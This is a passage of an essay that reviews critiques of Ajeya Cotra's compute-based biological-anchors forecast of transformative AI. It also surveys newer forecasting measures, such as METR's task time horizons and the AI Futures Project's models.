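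Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, and he singled out the input that turned out to be most wrong. He calculated that if compute requirements halved only every two to three years, methods would have become about fifty times more efficient since 2006, so 2006 methods with fifty times the compute could match the AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false. If efficiency instead triples every year, the factor is 14 million, and even that might not be enough, because old methods eventually stop improving however much compute they get. In the same comments, the alignment researcher Mark Xu suggested that each method works only within a certain range of compute, and that new methods matter mainly because they extend the range. Effective compute is therefore a reasonable measure over a few years but poor over decades.

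The evidence gives less support to Yudkowsky's expectation that developers would reach human-level AI by a different kind of method. Alexander thinks no such shift has occurred and that progress has mostly followed the scaling trends Cotra relied on. Methods have changed in smaller steps. Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts, which trains a network in parts and combines them, as an example of a technique that could make Cotra's figures obsolete, though he said he didn't really expect it to succeed. DeepSeek-V3 uses it, along with other methods.

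Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI forecasting, defended the focus on compute. Over the history of AI, compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few orders, so he thought compute explained more of the progress. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year. Since 2020, compute and algorithms have contributed about equally, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms adding a further 3-fold.

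Other critics accepted the framework but doubted its inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model's conclusion mostly followed from assuming that Moore's law would continue. If hardware improves for long enough, even as much compute as evolution used becomes affordable. His main objection has mattered little so far, because spending has grown faster than chips have improved. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to be the most serious weakness.

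Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought in 2022 that the model was overconfident. Cotra had given the horizon and the brain estimate wide ranges, but she assumed fixed rates for algorithmic progress and for changes in the price of compute. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than she did. Later evidence supports him on both points. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast, and a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for algorithmic progress would have made those dates much more likely.

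Before Cotra released the report, the economist David Roodman had a different main reservation. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022) criticizes its "ecumenical" approach, which gave weight to many incompatible estimates. Alexander finds that this made little difference to the median, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, leaving the one based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He can't tell whether this result came from good method or luck.

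It is harder to settle whether the inputs were honest guesses. Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable inputs had helped the model produce a forecast of thirty years, and a commenter on Alexander's review wondered whether Cotra would have changed other inputs to keep a respectable date. Alexander thinks this unlikely, because Cotra used practically the only suitable study. By 2022 she had moved her own median forecast to 2040.

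### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, traces one line of compute-based forecasts from Moravec and Kurzweil to Cotra and Davidson. Newer models, including its own, still track compute and algorithms, but they rely less on comparisons with the brain to estimate how much progress remains. They start from what AI systems can already do, using evidence such as measured gains in programmers' productivity and the revenue of AI companies.

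One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks how it grows. The measure resembles Cotra's horizon, but researchers can measure it in existing systems. According to Alexander, the best models had time horizons close to a full day in early 2026. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. That threshold is also a judgement, but forecasters can revise it as they see what systems with longer horizons do.

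Productivity is hard to measure. METR (2026) lists cases in which AI has contributed to AI research, such as faster ways of training a small language model, but warns that people mostly report successes and that the contributions are hard to compare with human effort. Forecasters can also look for faster improvement in the capabilities of new models, but they can see it only after the models exist. To attribute it to AI, they have to separate out the effects of human research and larger training runs.

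Even with the new methods, forecasters don't agree on what to forecast. Cotra forecast AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, Davidson forecast the automation of every economic task, and some people already call current language models "artificial general intelligence" because they can do such a wide range of things. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of these models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.
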